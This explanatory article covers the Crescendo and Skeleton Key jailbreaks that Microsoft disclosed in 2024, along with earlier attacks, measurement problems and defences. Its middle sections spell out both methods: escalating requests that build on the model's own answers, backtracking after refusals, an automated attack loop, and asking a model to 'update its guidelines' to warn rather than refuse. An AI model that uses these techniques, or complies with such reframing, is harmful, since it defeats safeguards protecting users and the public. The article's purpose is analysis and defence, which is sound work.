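# Crescendo and Skeleton Key: the two AI jailbreaks Microsoft disclosed in 2024

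## Jailbreaks and model safeguards before April 2024

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. Microsoft published two jailbreaks in 2024, Crescendo in April and Skeleton Key in June. Crescendo leads a chat model towards forbidden content through a series of harmless-looking messages. Skeleton Key asks the model to attach a warning to such content instead of refusing to write it. Both worked on models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta.

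*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024), a paper by three Microsoft employees, described Crescendo. Mark Russinovich later announced Skeleton Key on the company's security blog. He is chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, and joined the company in 2006 when it bought Winternals Software, which he had co-founded, according to Microsoft's profile *Mark Russinovich*. Microsoft builds its own AI products, chiefly the Copilot assistants. It also hosts models on Azure for customers who are building applications, and some of those models come from OpenAI and other companies, so a weakness in another company's model can be a weakness in a service that Microsoft sells.

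### How a chat model comes to refuse

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. Some of that writing is objectionable, and Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that a model trained only this far can generate a great deal of such material. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and decline certain requests. Zou and colleagues call this second stage an after-the-fact "repair" of a model that is already capable of harm.

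*Llama 2* (2023), the paper that accompanied Meta's models of the same name, describes how such safety training can work. Meta's researchers first collected prompts designed to provoke bad answers, paired them with safe answers and trained the model on the pairs. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained a second model, the reward model, on people's preferences so that it could score answers for safety, and then trained the chat model further to give answers that scored well. Finally, in a step called context distillation, they put an instruction to be safe and responsible before each prompt, recorded the more cautious answers that resulted, and trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

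A second safeguard, used when the model is running, is the system message, a set of instructions that the application's developer gives the model before the user's first message. It can describe the product, set a tone or forbid topics. Meta supplied a default system message for Llama 2's chat models that asked for safe behaviour, and *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) cites experiments in which adding it improved safety. But the system message is only text. As Zou and colleagues illustrate, a chat program joins it to the user's message and passes both to the model as a single prompt. The system message works only because the model has been trained to tend to follow it, so anything that weakens that tendency also makes the system message less effective.

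Content filters are separate from the model and can block messages before they reach it (input filters) or its answers before they reach the user (output filters). The filters available in 2023 did little against jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested three of them on jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. The best, OpenAI's moderation service, lowered the share of successful attempts by about nine percentage points, and the other two lowered it by three points or less.

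The number of these layers an attacker has to defeat depends on how they access the model. Someone running a downloaded copy of Llama 2 faces little beyond the safety training. In a commercial chat product, the attacker's message has to get through the input filter, the model has to answer despite its training and system message, and the answer has to get through the output filter. An attack can succeed at one layer and fail at the next, such as when the model writes the forbidden text but the output filter blocks it.

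### What a jailbreak changes

A model's refusal is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge to answer. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two failure modes to explain why safety training fails. Their explanation, which later work has largely adopted, is based on the idea that a model can have an ability but decline to use it.

They call one of them competing objectives. Models are trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. In one test, the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looked harmless, so the model followed it. In ordinary text, a refusal is very unlikely after such an opening, so the model went on to answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the phrase with a plain greeting.

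The other is mismatched generalisation. The first stage of training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that safety training never covered. For instance, GPT-4 could read requests in a standard computer encoding but had probably never been trained to refuse them in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and adds that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its data because it uses comparatively little data.

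Wei and colleagues tested attacks built on the two ideas against GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests evaluated, including all 32 in a set adapted from the developers' own safety testing. The models had refused such requests when asked plainly, but their answers to the reworded versions showed that they could already produce the content. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success without grading its accuracy, so some answers may have been wrong, though the researchers remarked that the answers often seemed informative.

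Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes the effect of every jailbreak as "narrowing the gap between what the model is capable of doing" and "what it is willing to do", where "willing" refers to what the model will output with its safeguards working. Such a jailbreak is therefore limited to what the model could already do with the user's permissions, and it does not by itself expose another customer's data or give the user control of the system. How much harm it does depends on what the safeguards were preventing the model from doing, which for a weak model may be very little.

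In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, whereas in an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document, web page or email that an innocent user later asks the model to process. In Microsoft's example, an assistant summarising an email follows instructions hidden in it to search the user's mailbox for password resets and send what it finds to the attacker. Ken Archer, a product manager at Microsoft, says such attacks are possible because language models cannot tell a user's instructions from the material they are working on, since both arrive in one stream of text. Ho reports Archer's view in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* and rates indirect attacks as the greater risk because they can expose private information to outsiders. Crescendo and Skeleton Key are both direct attacks by a user who already has legitimate access to the model.

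### Earlier attacks, and the filters that suited them

The best-known early jailbreaks were role-play prompts. "Do Anything Now", or DAN, instructs the model to play a character that is free of the model's usual rules, and so works against both the safety training and the system message. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 user accounts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments that models process), about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts.

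In July 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the writing of jailbreaks. Their program searches for a suffix, often meaningless to a reader, that can be added to a harmful request to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The search needs access to a model's internals, but suffixes found on open models also worked on some closed ones.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) followed in October. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) used one language model to write a jailbreak prompt, read the target model's answer and revise the prompt until it worked. The attacker works through a series of exchanges, but the target model receives each prompt without the previous ones, so the successful attack is single-turn, meaning that it fits in one message.

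Many-shot jailbreaking also fits in one message, though a very long one. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), published on 2 April, describes filling a prompt with up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adding the real question at the end. The model continues the pattern set by the examples.

Two other attacks in the Crescendo paper's comparison are multi-turn, meaning they spread over several messages. *Leveraging the Context through Multi-Round Interactions for Jailbreaking Attacks* (Cheng, Georgopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes the Contextual Interaction Attack, in which a helper model writes a few innocuous preliminary questions and the attacker puts them to the target model before asking for what they want. *Chain of Attack* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack of the same name that measures after each turn whether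 the target model's answer has moved closer in meaning to the goal, then goes on, rewrites the message or steps back accordingly. It appeared in May 2024, a month after Crescendo, so it is not strictly a predecessor. It is also unclear who had the general idea first, since Cheng and colleagues present theirs as the first multi-turn approach, while Yang and colleagues cite multi-turn attacks from 2023.

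A filter that judges one message at a time is a sensible defence against single-turn attacks, because the whole attack is in that message. A role-play prompt includes instructions to disregard the rules, and people reuse it nearly word for word. An optimised suffix is an odd string attached to a harmful request that is still readable. Many-shot prompts contain pages of harmful questions and answers. Russinovich and colleagues argue that input filters can deal effectively with such attacks once someone has discovered them, since the inputs often contain identifiable malicious content. Anthropic's experience with many-shot prompts supports this. Extra training only increased the number of dialogues the jailbreak needed to work, whereas classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model cut the success rate in one case from 61% to 2%.

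The poor results that Shen and colleagues found in 2023 show that real filters fell well short of this. Still, better training can help a filter catch harmful messages it misses, because the harmful content is there in the message. The Contextual Interaction Attack is harder to catch this way because its designers made each preliminary question as harmless as they could. The direction of the conversation reveals the attack, and no single message contains it. Crescendo poses the same problem.

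### Two ways to count success

Researchers compare jailbreaks by how often they work, using two measures with similar names. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a human or automatic judge rates as successful. The at-least-once rate, which Russinovich and colleagues call the binary success rate, is the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts succeeded. For a multi-turn attack, one attempt is a whole conversation.

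Suppose that researchers try two methods on five tasks, with ten attempts at each task. The numbers below are invented.

| | Method X: successes in 10 attempts | Method Y: successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Task 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Task 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Task 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Task 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack success rate | 29 of 50 (58%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| At-least-once rate | 3 of 5 (60%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |

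Method X is far more reliable, but Method Y eventually succeeds on every task. An attacker who can retry freely and recognise a good answer may care more about eventual success. However, the chance of eventual success rises simply with more attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance.

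In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) showed that repeated tries can produce a high success rate even without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and put each one, unaltered, to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times, at a setting that makes answers more random. Scored by an automatic judge, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had scored 88%, also counting the best of about 50 tries, though with a slightly different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues add that published studies often use "attack success rate" for either the single-try rate or the best-of-several rate without making clear which, and that some of the 160 requests were not really harmful.

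The choice of judge can change the result just as much. Some early studies, including *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, so a rambling or useless reply could pass. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, 88% of the time, but passed 16% of the answers they had rejected. Llama Guard, a classifier built for safety checks, wrongly passed only 7% but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they preferred to undercount. If exactly half of a set of answers were real jailbreaks, those error rates would produce a measured success rate of about 54% with GPT-4 as the judge and 30% with Llama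 Guard.

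## April 2024: Crescendo, an attack by gradual escalation

Russinovich and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 2 April 2024. They revised it that September and again in February 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference, in August 2025. The revisions added some of the paper's main results, including the comparison with other jailbreaks.

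### How the escalation works

A Crescendo conversation opens with a harmless general question about the subject of the forbidden content, so the model answers. Each later message picks up something in the model's previous answer and asks for a little more. By the end, the model has written most of what the attacker needs, and the last request asks only for a small change or addition. The attacker avoids stating the goal and refers to the model's own text wherever possible. Russinovich and colleagues report that the attack takes fewer than ten messages, and fewer than five for most tasks. It requires no access to the model's internals, only a chat system that keeps the conversation history.

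According to the paper, Crescendo works because language models tend to continue patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one. They tested the idea on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 because its output probabilities are public. It was the only open model in their study at the time.

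The researchers first surrounded a friendly sentence with increasingly angry ones. As the text became angrier, the model became more likely to produce a particular swear word next, which is roughly what one would expect of any system trained to predict text. The more informative experiment used a short Crescendo attack to try to get a paragraph containing the same word. The attack asked for a short history of English profanity, then a short history of the word, and then a paragraph using "it". The researchers left out or reworded parts of this sequence and measured how likely the model was to comply with the last request.

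| Requests, in order | Compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| History of the word | 36.2% |
| History of profanity, history of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word, paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| History of profanity, history of the word, paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| The same three, but with "the f-word" in place of "it" | under 1% |

The last two rows are the most striking because the earlier conversation and the task are the same, yet the model almost always complies with one wording and almost never with the other. Even a euphemism for the word brought back the refusal when it appeared in the user's own message. This is why Crescendo relies so heavily on referring to the model's earlier answers.

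Russinovich and colleagues then fed the model its own earlier answer one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance generally rose with each added sentence, except where a sentence contained a reminder that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but when they removed it, the probability still reached 100%. Removing other influential sentences gave similar results, so no single sentence seems to have caused the rise.

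These percentages are probabilities of the model's first word, not counts of finished paragraphs. Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I" and an acceptance with "Sure", so the researchers used those two words as stand-ins for failure and success. The experiment also tested only one swear word on one rather cautious model. When asked directly for the history of the word, a harmless request, the model was more likely to refuse than to answer. The first question worked partly by overcoming this excess caution, and the experiment does not measure how much the same effect contributes when the goal is dangerous.

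### Tests by hand

For more serious goals, the researchers carried out Crescendo by hand on ten tasks against seven systems: ChatGPT with GPT-4, Google's Gemini services with Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's chat service with Claude 2 and Claude 3, and Meta's Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. They made at most four attempts at each task. When a model refused a message, they usually backtracked, which means deleting the refused message and trying another in its place. ChatGPT and Gemini let any user do this by editing a message. Where a service had no such feature, the researchers started a new conversation.

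The attack failed in only one of the 70 combinations, when Gemini Ultra did not produce a recipe for an illegal drug. Gemini Pro produced both the recipe and a sex scene, but both answers triggered an output filter in Google's service. The authors repeated the attack through Google's programming interface (API) without the filter and confirmed that it worked on the model itself. The paper's introduction describes Claude 2 as totally resistant to the sex scene task, but the results table marks that attack as a success.

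The table records only whether the authors judged the attack to have succeeded at least once on each task, so a success on the fourth attempt counts the same as one on the first. The tasks also differ a great deal in how much harm a success would do. They include the drug recipe and a white nationalist manifesto, but also a rant about inflation full of swearing and a story in which one man cuts another with a knife, a kind of scene that is common in published fiction.

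The researchers extended some of the attacks. In one conversation, they ran a second Crescendo after the first, adding quotations from copyrighted novels to the manifesto. They also asked systems that could generate pictures to illustrate the finished text, and obtained images that the systems refused to make when asked directly.

### Crescendomation

An attack by hand depends on the skill of the person typing. To test Crescendo on a larger scale, the authors wrote Crescendomation, a program that conducts the conversation through an API. They used GPT-4 both to write the messages and to judge the answers. The program first gives the attacking model a description of Crescendo and examples of successful attacks, then repeats these steps:

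1. The attacking model writes the next message, drawing on the goal, the target model's latest answer, and a log of earlier messages, summarised answers and scores.
2. The program adds the message to the conversation and sends it to the target model.
3. A "refusal judge" checks whether the target model refused or a content filter intervened. If so, the program backtracks. It removes the message from the target model's conversation but keeps it in the attacker's log, marked as refused or filtered.
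4. If the target model answered, another judge decides whether the answer accomplishes the task, scores it from 0 to 100 and explains the decision. A secondary judge reviews the explanation and can reverse the verdict. The program adds the result to the log.

Each run had at most ten rounds and ten backtracks. Backtracking gives the attacker a considerable advantage because the attacking model learns from every refusal, while the target model receives a conversation with no refusals in it.

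GPT-4's safety training interfered with its work as both attacker and judge. It sometimes refused to write the attack messages. When judging, it sometimes found that an answer accomplished the task but marked it as a failure because the answer broke safety rules. The authors added the secondary judge mainly to correct these judging errors.

### Benchmark results

The main comparison used 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection that Zou and colleagues published with their suffix attack. The researchers ran Crescendomation ten times on each request, against GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, and did the same with three of the four rival attacks. GPT-4 judged the results of every attack. In the table, the first figure is the average attack success rate and the figure in brackets is the at-least-once rate.

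| Attack | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% (98%) | 82.6% (100%) |
| PAIR | 40.0% (76%) | 33.0% (80%) |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% (86%) | 35.4% (88%) |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% (82%) | 42.4% (92%) |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% (22%) | 24.0% (24%) |

Crescendo ranked first on both measures for both models. On GPT-4 it failed on only one request, and every other attack in the comparison failed on that request too.

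The paper's abstract reports "29-61% higher performance" for Crescendo than for rival attacks on GPT-4, and 49–71% on Gemini Pro. Each figure is the gap between Crescendo's success rate and a rival's, divided by Crescendo's rate. For PAIR, the closest rival on GPT-4, the calculation is (56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 = 29%. Dividing by PAIR's rate instead, the usual way to calculate a relative increase, gives about 41%. The abstract's figures therefore understate the relative increase, though they are larger than the gap in percentage points, which is 16.2 for PAIR.

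The rival attacks were not all tested on equal terms. Anthropic had released no code for many-shot jailbreaking, so the authors built their own version, using malicious examples from another dataset. They also cut the number of examples to 100, partly because of GPT-4's input-length limit. Anthropic had used up to 256 and found that longer prompts worked better. Chain of Attack ran with its default settings, which already include parallel runs, and its two rates are identical. Its at-least-once rate is not comparable with figures that count the best of ten separate runs.

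The attacks also differ in what counts as one attempt. A run of Crescendomation could produce as many as ten answers and succeeded if the judge approved at least one, while a many-shot attempt produces only one answer. This is partly a real strength of Crescendo, since an attacker can keep talking, but it means the averages do not compare success rates per answer.

The authors also compared Crescendo with many-shot jailbreaking on GPT-4, using 100 random tasks from a second benchmark, HarmBench. Crescendo's average success rate was 63.2%, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. Crescendo succeeded at least once on 91 tasks, compared with 70 for many-shot jailbreaking, and the authors then completed the remaining nine by hand. They call many-shot jailbreaking the best overall baseline on both measures, although PAIR had a higher average on GPT-4 in the AdvBench comparison.

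Neither comparison can have been in the first version of the paper. Both include many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic published the day that version appeared, and the AdvBench comparison also includes Chain of Attack, from May 2024. The manual tests of Llama 3 must also be later, since Meta released that model on 18 April. SC Media's April news report, *Microsoft’s ‘AI Watchdog’ defends against new LLM jailbreak method*, describes an earlier set of results, in which Crescendomation had a 100% success rate at getting GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 70B to write election misinformation and profane rants.

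Those two tasks were among the easiest of the 15 that the authors devised. Across all 15, Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 generally refused more often than the other models. Llama 2 resisted the automated attack completely on the manifesto and on a sexually explicit scene, though the authors say they succeeded at both by hand. Its smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, resisted about as well as the largest.

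The researchers also replayed questions that had worked on one model against another. This worked for most tasks, including at least 90% of the time for the election article, but almost never for the manifesto or the explicit scene. Many of the replayed questions referred to answers the new model had never given, so the test probably underestimates how well an attack can transfer. The results do suggest that a fixed script works poorly compared with adapting each question to the target model's last answer.

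### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4's role as judge matters more here than in a test that only scores finished answers, because its verdicts also guided the attack. The attacking model could keep revising its approach until GPT-4 rated an answer a success, and an answer rated that way by mistake would still count. The researchers checked the highest-scoring results by hand to remove such errors. They report that the secondary judge made far fewer mistakes than the first, but they give no error rate for either.

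The researchers also scored the answers with two commercial moderation services, Google's Perspective API and Microsoft's Azure content filter. These agreed with the GPT-4 judge on some subjects. GPT-4's best answer to a request for instructions for making a petrol bomb received 90 out of 100 from the judge and 5 out of 7 for violence from Azure. But for an article calling climate change a hoax, the judge's highest score was 100 and Azure's was 0. Azure has no category for misinformation, so its score is little evidence of whether the attack worked, but an output filter of this kind would let such an article through.

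Later users of the technique ran into the same difficulty. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers automated Crescendo with PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for testing AI systems. They gave the scoring model written criteria for success, but its verdicts did not always match them, so the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm the results. Crescendo's success on a wide range of tasks is well supported, since its developers also produced many of the results manually, but the exact averages are less certain.

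### Disclosure and the release of the tool

The authors told the affected companies about the weakness before publishing it, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. They also sent them Crescendomation and examples of successful manual attacks. In *Crescendo*, an article for USENIX's online magazine, Russinovich and Salem (2025) name the companies as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic and say they were notified "three months before publication". One company, which they do not identify, worked with them to improve its filters.

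The publication in question is almost certainly the first version of the paper. Microsoft wrote in a blog post on 11 April 2024 that it had already shared the findings with other AI vendors, so the notice can't have come three months before the August 2025 conference. Three months before 2 April would have been early January 2024, although neither the article nor the paper gives a date. If that is right, Anthropic and Meta knew about Crescendo before they released Claude 3 in March and Llama 3 in April, and the manual attacks still succeeded on both. A few months may have been too short to retrain a nearly finished model.

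The authors also released Crescendomation as part of PyRIT, and an archived copy of the code, *PyRIT* (2025), accompanies the conference paper. Russinovich and Salem argue that most defences concentrate on single prompts and that publishing the attack exposes this blind spot. They want other researchers, and the teams that test companies' models by attacking them, to use the tool. The paper also suggests using it to generate Crescendo conversations on many subjects, then training models on them to resist the attack.

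Anyone who can hold a conversation can attempt Crescendo by hand, so the program adds little for someone with a single harmful goal. It makes the attack possible at scale, which a developer needs to test a model on hundreds of tasks before release. An attacker with API access can use it the same way.

### Microsoft's changes to its own products

Microsoft wrote in its blog post that its standard prompt filter, which judged messages one at a time, could not detect Crescendo at first, and that searching for keywords was not enough either. The model was also less likely to refuse, because each request went only slightly beyond what it had just written.

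Microsoft's first remedy was a multi-turn prompt filter, which examines the pattern of the whole conversation. The company found that passing the longer conversation to its existing detectors, unchanged, "significantly reduced the efficacy of Crescendo". The post does not give the attack's success rate before or after the change, or how often the filter blocked innocent conversations. Such blocking is a concern because an attack can open with questions that a student or journalist might ask. The post does give figures for Spotlighting, a defence against indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft says cut the success rate of those attacks from more than 20% to below the threshold of detection.

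The second was "AI Watchdog", a separate AI system trained on examples of attacks. SC Media describes it as checking both the user's messages and the model's answers. Microsoft argues that because AI Watchdog is separate, malicious instructions aimed at the chat model will not influence it. That separation helps most against attacks such as role-play prompts. Against Crescendo, checking the answers is probably more useful, since they contain the harmful content that the questions leave out.

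Microsoft also said it had updated the language model technology behind its AI products, including the Copilot assistants, to reduce the effect of Crescendo. It did not explain what the updates changed or publish a test of the updated assistants.

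## June 2024: Skeleton Key, a request for warnings instead of refusals

Russinovich found the second jailbreak by chance. As he told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast in *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), he was trying out Meta's new Llama 3 one Sunday evening and asked whether it had a system message. The model replied that it had none and described its guidelines. When he asked whether it could modify them, it answered that it could if he wanted it to behave or talk in a certain way. He then asked for uncensored answers for research, with a warning before anything harmful, and the model explained how to make a petrol bomb. He thought at first that Meta had left a gap in its safety training, but most of the other companies' models he tried had the same weakness.

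Russinovich briefly mentioned the technique in May 2024 at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for developers, calling it "Master Key". Microsoft described it in full in a blog post on 26 June, calling it Skeleton Key because of its "full bypass abilities". The post gives no reason for dropping the earlier name. *MasterKey* (2023), an unrelated paper, had already used that name for a program that writes jailbreak prompts.

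### Adding to the guidelines

In a Skeleton Key attack, the user asks the model to add to its guidelines rather than abandon them. Under the new rule, the model answers every request and puts a warning before any answer it would otherwise have refused to give. If the attack works, the model confirms that it has updated its guidelines, and the user can then ask for forbidden content directly.

Much of the request resembles something a model should accept. People often ask chat models to change their tone or format, and developers train the models to comply. A careful writer might also add a warning to dangerous material. The request keeps this sign of caution but removes the refusal that would withhold the content, and an attacker can ignore the warning.

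Some models did not comply with Russinovich's first wording, but complied when he added that the conversation was taking place in a safe research setting, among people trained in ethics and safety. The claim is plausible because people who test models for a living do need to see harmful answers, but a model that has only the text of the conversation cannot check it. Russinovich compares language models to a bright, eager junior employee whom someone senior can talk into breaking company policy.

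Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, attribute the attack to the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues had described a year earlier, because it makes the aim of following instructions conflict with the aim of being safe. Skeleton Key's warning probably also works like the enthusiastic opening in Wei and colleagues' GPT-4 test, since it dictates how a harmful answer begins, and the most natural text to follow a warning label is the material it warns about. Microsoft did not test this explanation.

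Given these precedents, Skeleton Key is less new than Microsoft suggested by calling it a "newly discovered type" of jailbreak. Role-play prompts such as DAN had also told models to work under different rules. Skeleton Key's request for a warning instead of a refusal is more original. There seems to be no detailed published challenge to Microsoft's claim of novelty.

### Seven models and no success rates

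Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024 and lists seven models on which it worked: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R Plus. The tasks covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. According to Microsoft, all the affected models "complied fully and without censorship", apart from adding the warning.

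In the post, Microsoft does not say how many tasks there were, how many attempts each took, how often the attack succeeded or who judged the answers. The post includes a screenshot of an exchange about a petrol bomb, but no full transcripts. Microsoft calls Llama 3 and Gemini Pro "base" models and the other five "hosted", without defining either term. "Base" usually means a model that has not had instruction or safety training, which cannot be right for the Llama version named. Microsoft may have meant that its testers accessed those two models without the filters of a commercial service.

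According to Microsoft, Skeleton Key worked on models from six companies, which is enough to justify a security warning. Readers cannot tell from the post how reliable the attack was, which of the seven models resisted it best, whether it worked more often than Crescendo, or whether the models' answers were correct. Correctness matters most for a subject like bioweapons, where a model can give a fluent, detailed answer that would not work.

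*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of judge alone could matter. For attacks that use languages with little training data, the average measured success rate was 96.0% when answers were judged by keywords, but 2.7% when a language model judged them using the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, an existing benchmark.

An independent test of Skeleton Key produced more modest results than Microsoft's wording suggests. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested Skeleton Key prompts from Peng and colleagues' benchmark on three small open models. The attack success rate was 52.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, 42.9% on Qwen2.5 7B and 65.3% on Mistral 7B. The researchers took one answer per prompt, with no randomness, and used an automatic judge whose rules allow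 an answer with a warning to count as a success. They also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas Russinovich changed his wording when a model refused, so the results are not directly comparable.

All three of those models date from 2024 or earlier. TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked by a whole new type of Skeleton Key attacks* describes an informal trial soon after the announcement, in which Gemini gave instructions for a petrol bomb and ChatGPT refused. One request to each service is very little evidence. There seems to be no published success rate for Skeleton Key on a leading model of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how well the original technique would work today.

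### The GPT-4 exception

GPT-4 resisted the request in a user's message but accepted it in the system message. Most products that use GPT-4 do not let users write the system message, but people who use its API can. GPT-4's resistance therefore helped protect finished chatbots but did little to stop someone with their own API account.

Microsoft concluded that GPT-4's separation of system messages from user messages made it harder for attackers to override the model's behaviour. This is a reasonable inference, since the outcome depended on where the request appeared. However, Microsoft lists OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4o, among those that complied, and does not explain the difference.

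OpenAI researchers had recently proposed a way to strengthen this separation. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often give a developer's system message the same priority as a stranger's text. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put system messages first, user messages second and outside material, such as web pages, last. In the training examples, the model followed lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with the higher ones. When the two conflicted, it answered as though the lower-ranked instruction were absent, or refused if it could not otherwise proceed.

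This method probably does not explain GPT-4's resistance. OpenAI described GPT-4o mini, which came out after Microsoft's tests, as the first model to apply it. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's statement in *18th July 2024*, an entry on his software blog. GPT-4 may have had some earlier training for the same purpose.

The hierarchy is also an imperfect defence against jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues point out that jailbreaks target a model's safety training and often do not conflict with any earlier instruction. If a system message does not mention safety, it may contain nothing that overrides a user's request for new guidelines. The researchers deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, and resistance to them still improved by more than 30%. But according to the paper's appendix, they placed the test jailbreaks in the system message, so the improvement cannot have come from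 giving users a lower rank. The training may have made the model more cautious in general. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found early on that GPT-4o mini's new training had little effect on common prompt injections. He concluded that system instructions were "still not a security boundary", as Willison (2024) reported in *22nd July 2024*. Two years later, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cited several evaluations in which the ranking was brittle in commercial models.

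More recent training has worked better. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that a program could grade, such as a user trying to obtain a PIN that a higher-ranked message protects. During training, an attacking model kept revising the user's message to find weaknesses. The average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When the system message contained a safety policy, the rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts:

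| Model | Average attempts per task | At-least-once rate | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| With the new training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| With the new training and an output monitor | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The output monitor was the same model, used a second time to check each answer for violations of the hierarchy. Even with this monitor, persistent attackers succeeded on about one task in 14. The researchers left out jailbreaks for harmful content because a program cannot grade them objectively, so the figures are only indirect evidence about Skeleton Key.

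OpenAI now also reserves the system message for the model's provider and gives developers a separate rank between the system and the user. A developer who asks for new guidelines therefore no longer has the highest authority in the conversation, which in principle addresses the weakness Microsoft found in GPT-4. But on Guo and colleagues' test of conflicts between the system and developer ranks, the model scored 86% both before and after the new training.

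### What a filter can detect

In Skeleton Key, the attacker makes one open request for the model to change its guidelines and then asks direct questions, while in Crescendo the attacker never states the aim. A filter that checks one message at a time therefore has more chances to detect Skeleton Key, because it can flag either the request or a direct question. An output filter can also catch the answer, since the harmful content is explicit and may carry a warning label.

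Microsoft calls Skeleton Key a multi-turn attack, but it does not need a gradual build-up. In the company's screenshot, the model refuses a plain request, then complies once the user sends a revised version with the change of guidelines. That one message contains all the text a filter needs to recognise.

Skeleton Key prompts also tend to resemble one another. Chen and colleagues built databases of as many as 50,000 harmful prompts and searched them for the closest matches to new attacks. Once a database contained 8 to 16 Skeleton Key examples, nearly all the matches for a new Skeleton Key prompt were also Skeleton Key prompts. But the prompts all came from one benchmark, and attackers working independently would probably vary their wording more.

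Peng and colleagues tested whether a filter could learn to block jailbreaks from very few examples. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreaks, including Skeleton Key and Crescendo, and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each. They then retrained an input filter on the results. The attack success rate, as judged by another language model, fell by an average of 99.6% across three target models. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions of the attacks that the filter had not been trained on. The filter blocked slightly more ordinary questions than before. These averages cover all six jailbreaks, so they do not show whether Skeleton Key was easier to stop than Crescendo. They do suggest that a company can block a known attack quickly.

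### Disclosure and layered defences

Microsoft told the affected companies about Skeleton Key before publishing its post, but did not say when. The companies cannot have had the three months' notice that Russinovich and Salem describe for Crescendo, because Russinovich discovered the technique on Llama 3, which Meta released on 18 April, less than ten weeks before the post. He also explained the attack on the 19 June podcast, a week before Microsoft published the full description.

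The post does not report what the other companies changed. Dark Reading's *Dangerous AI Workaround* adds that administrators have to update their models to get any fixes the vendors have made.

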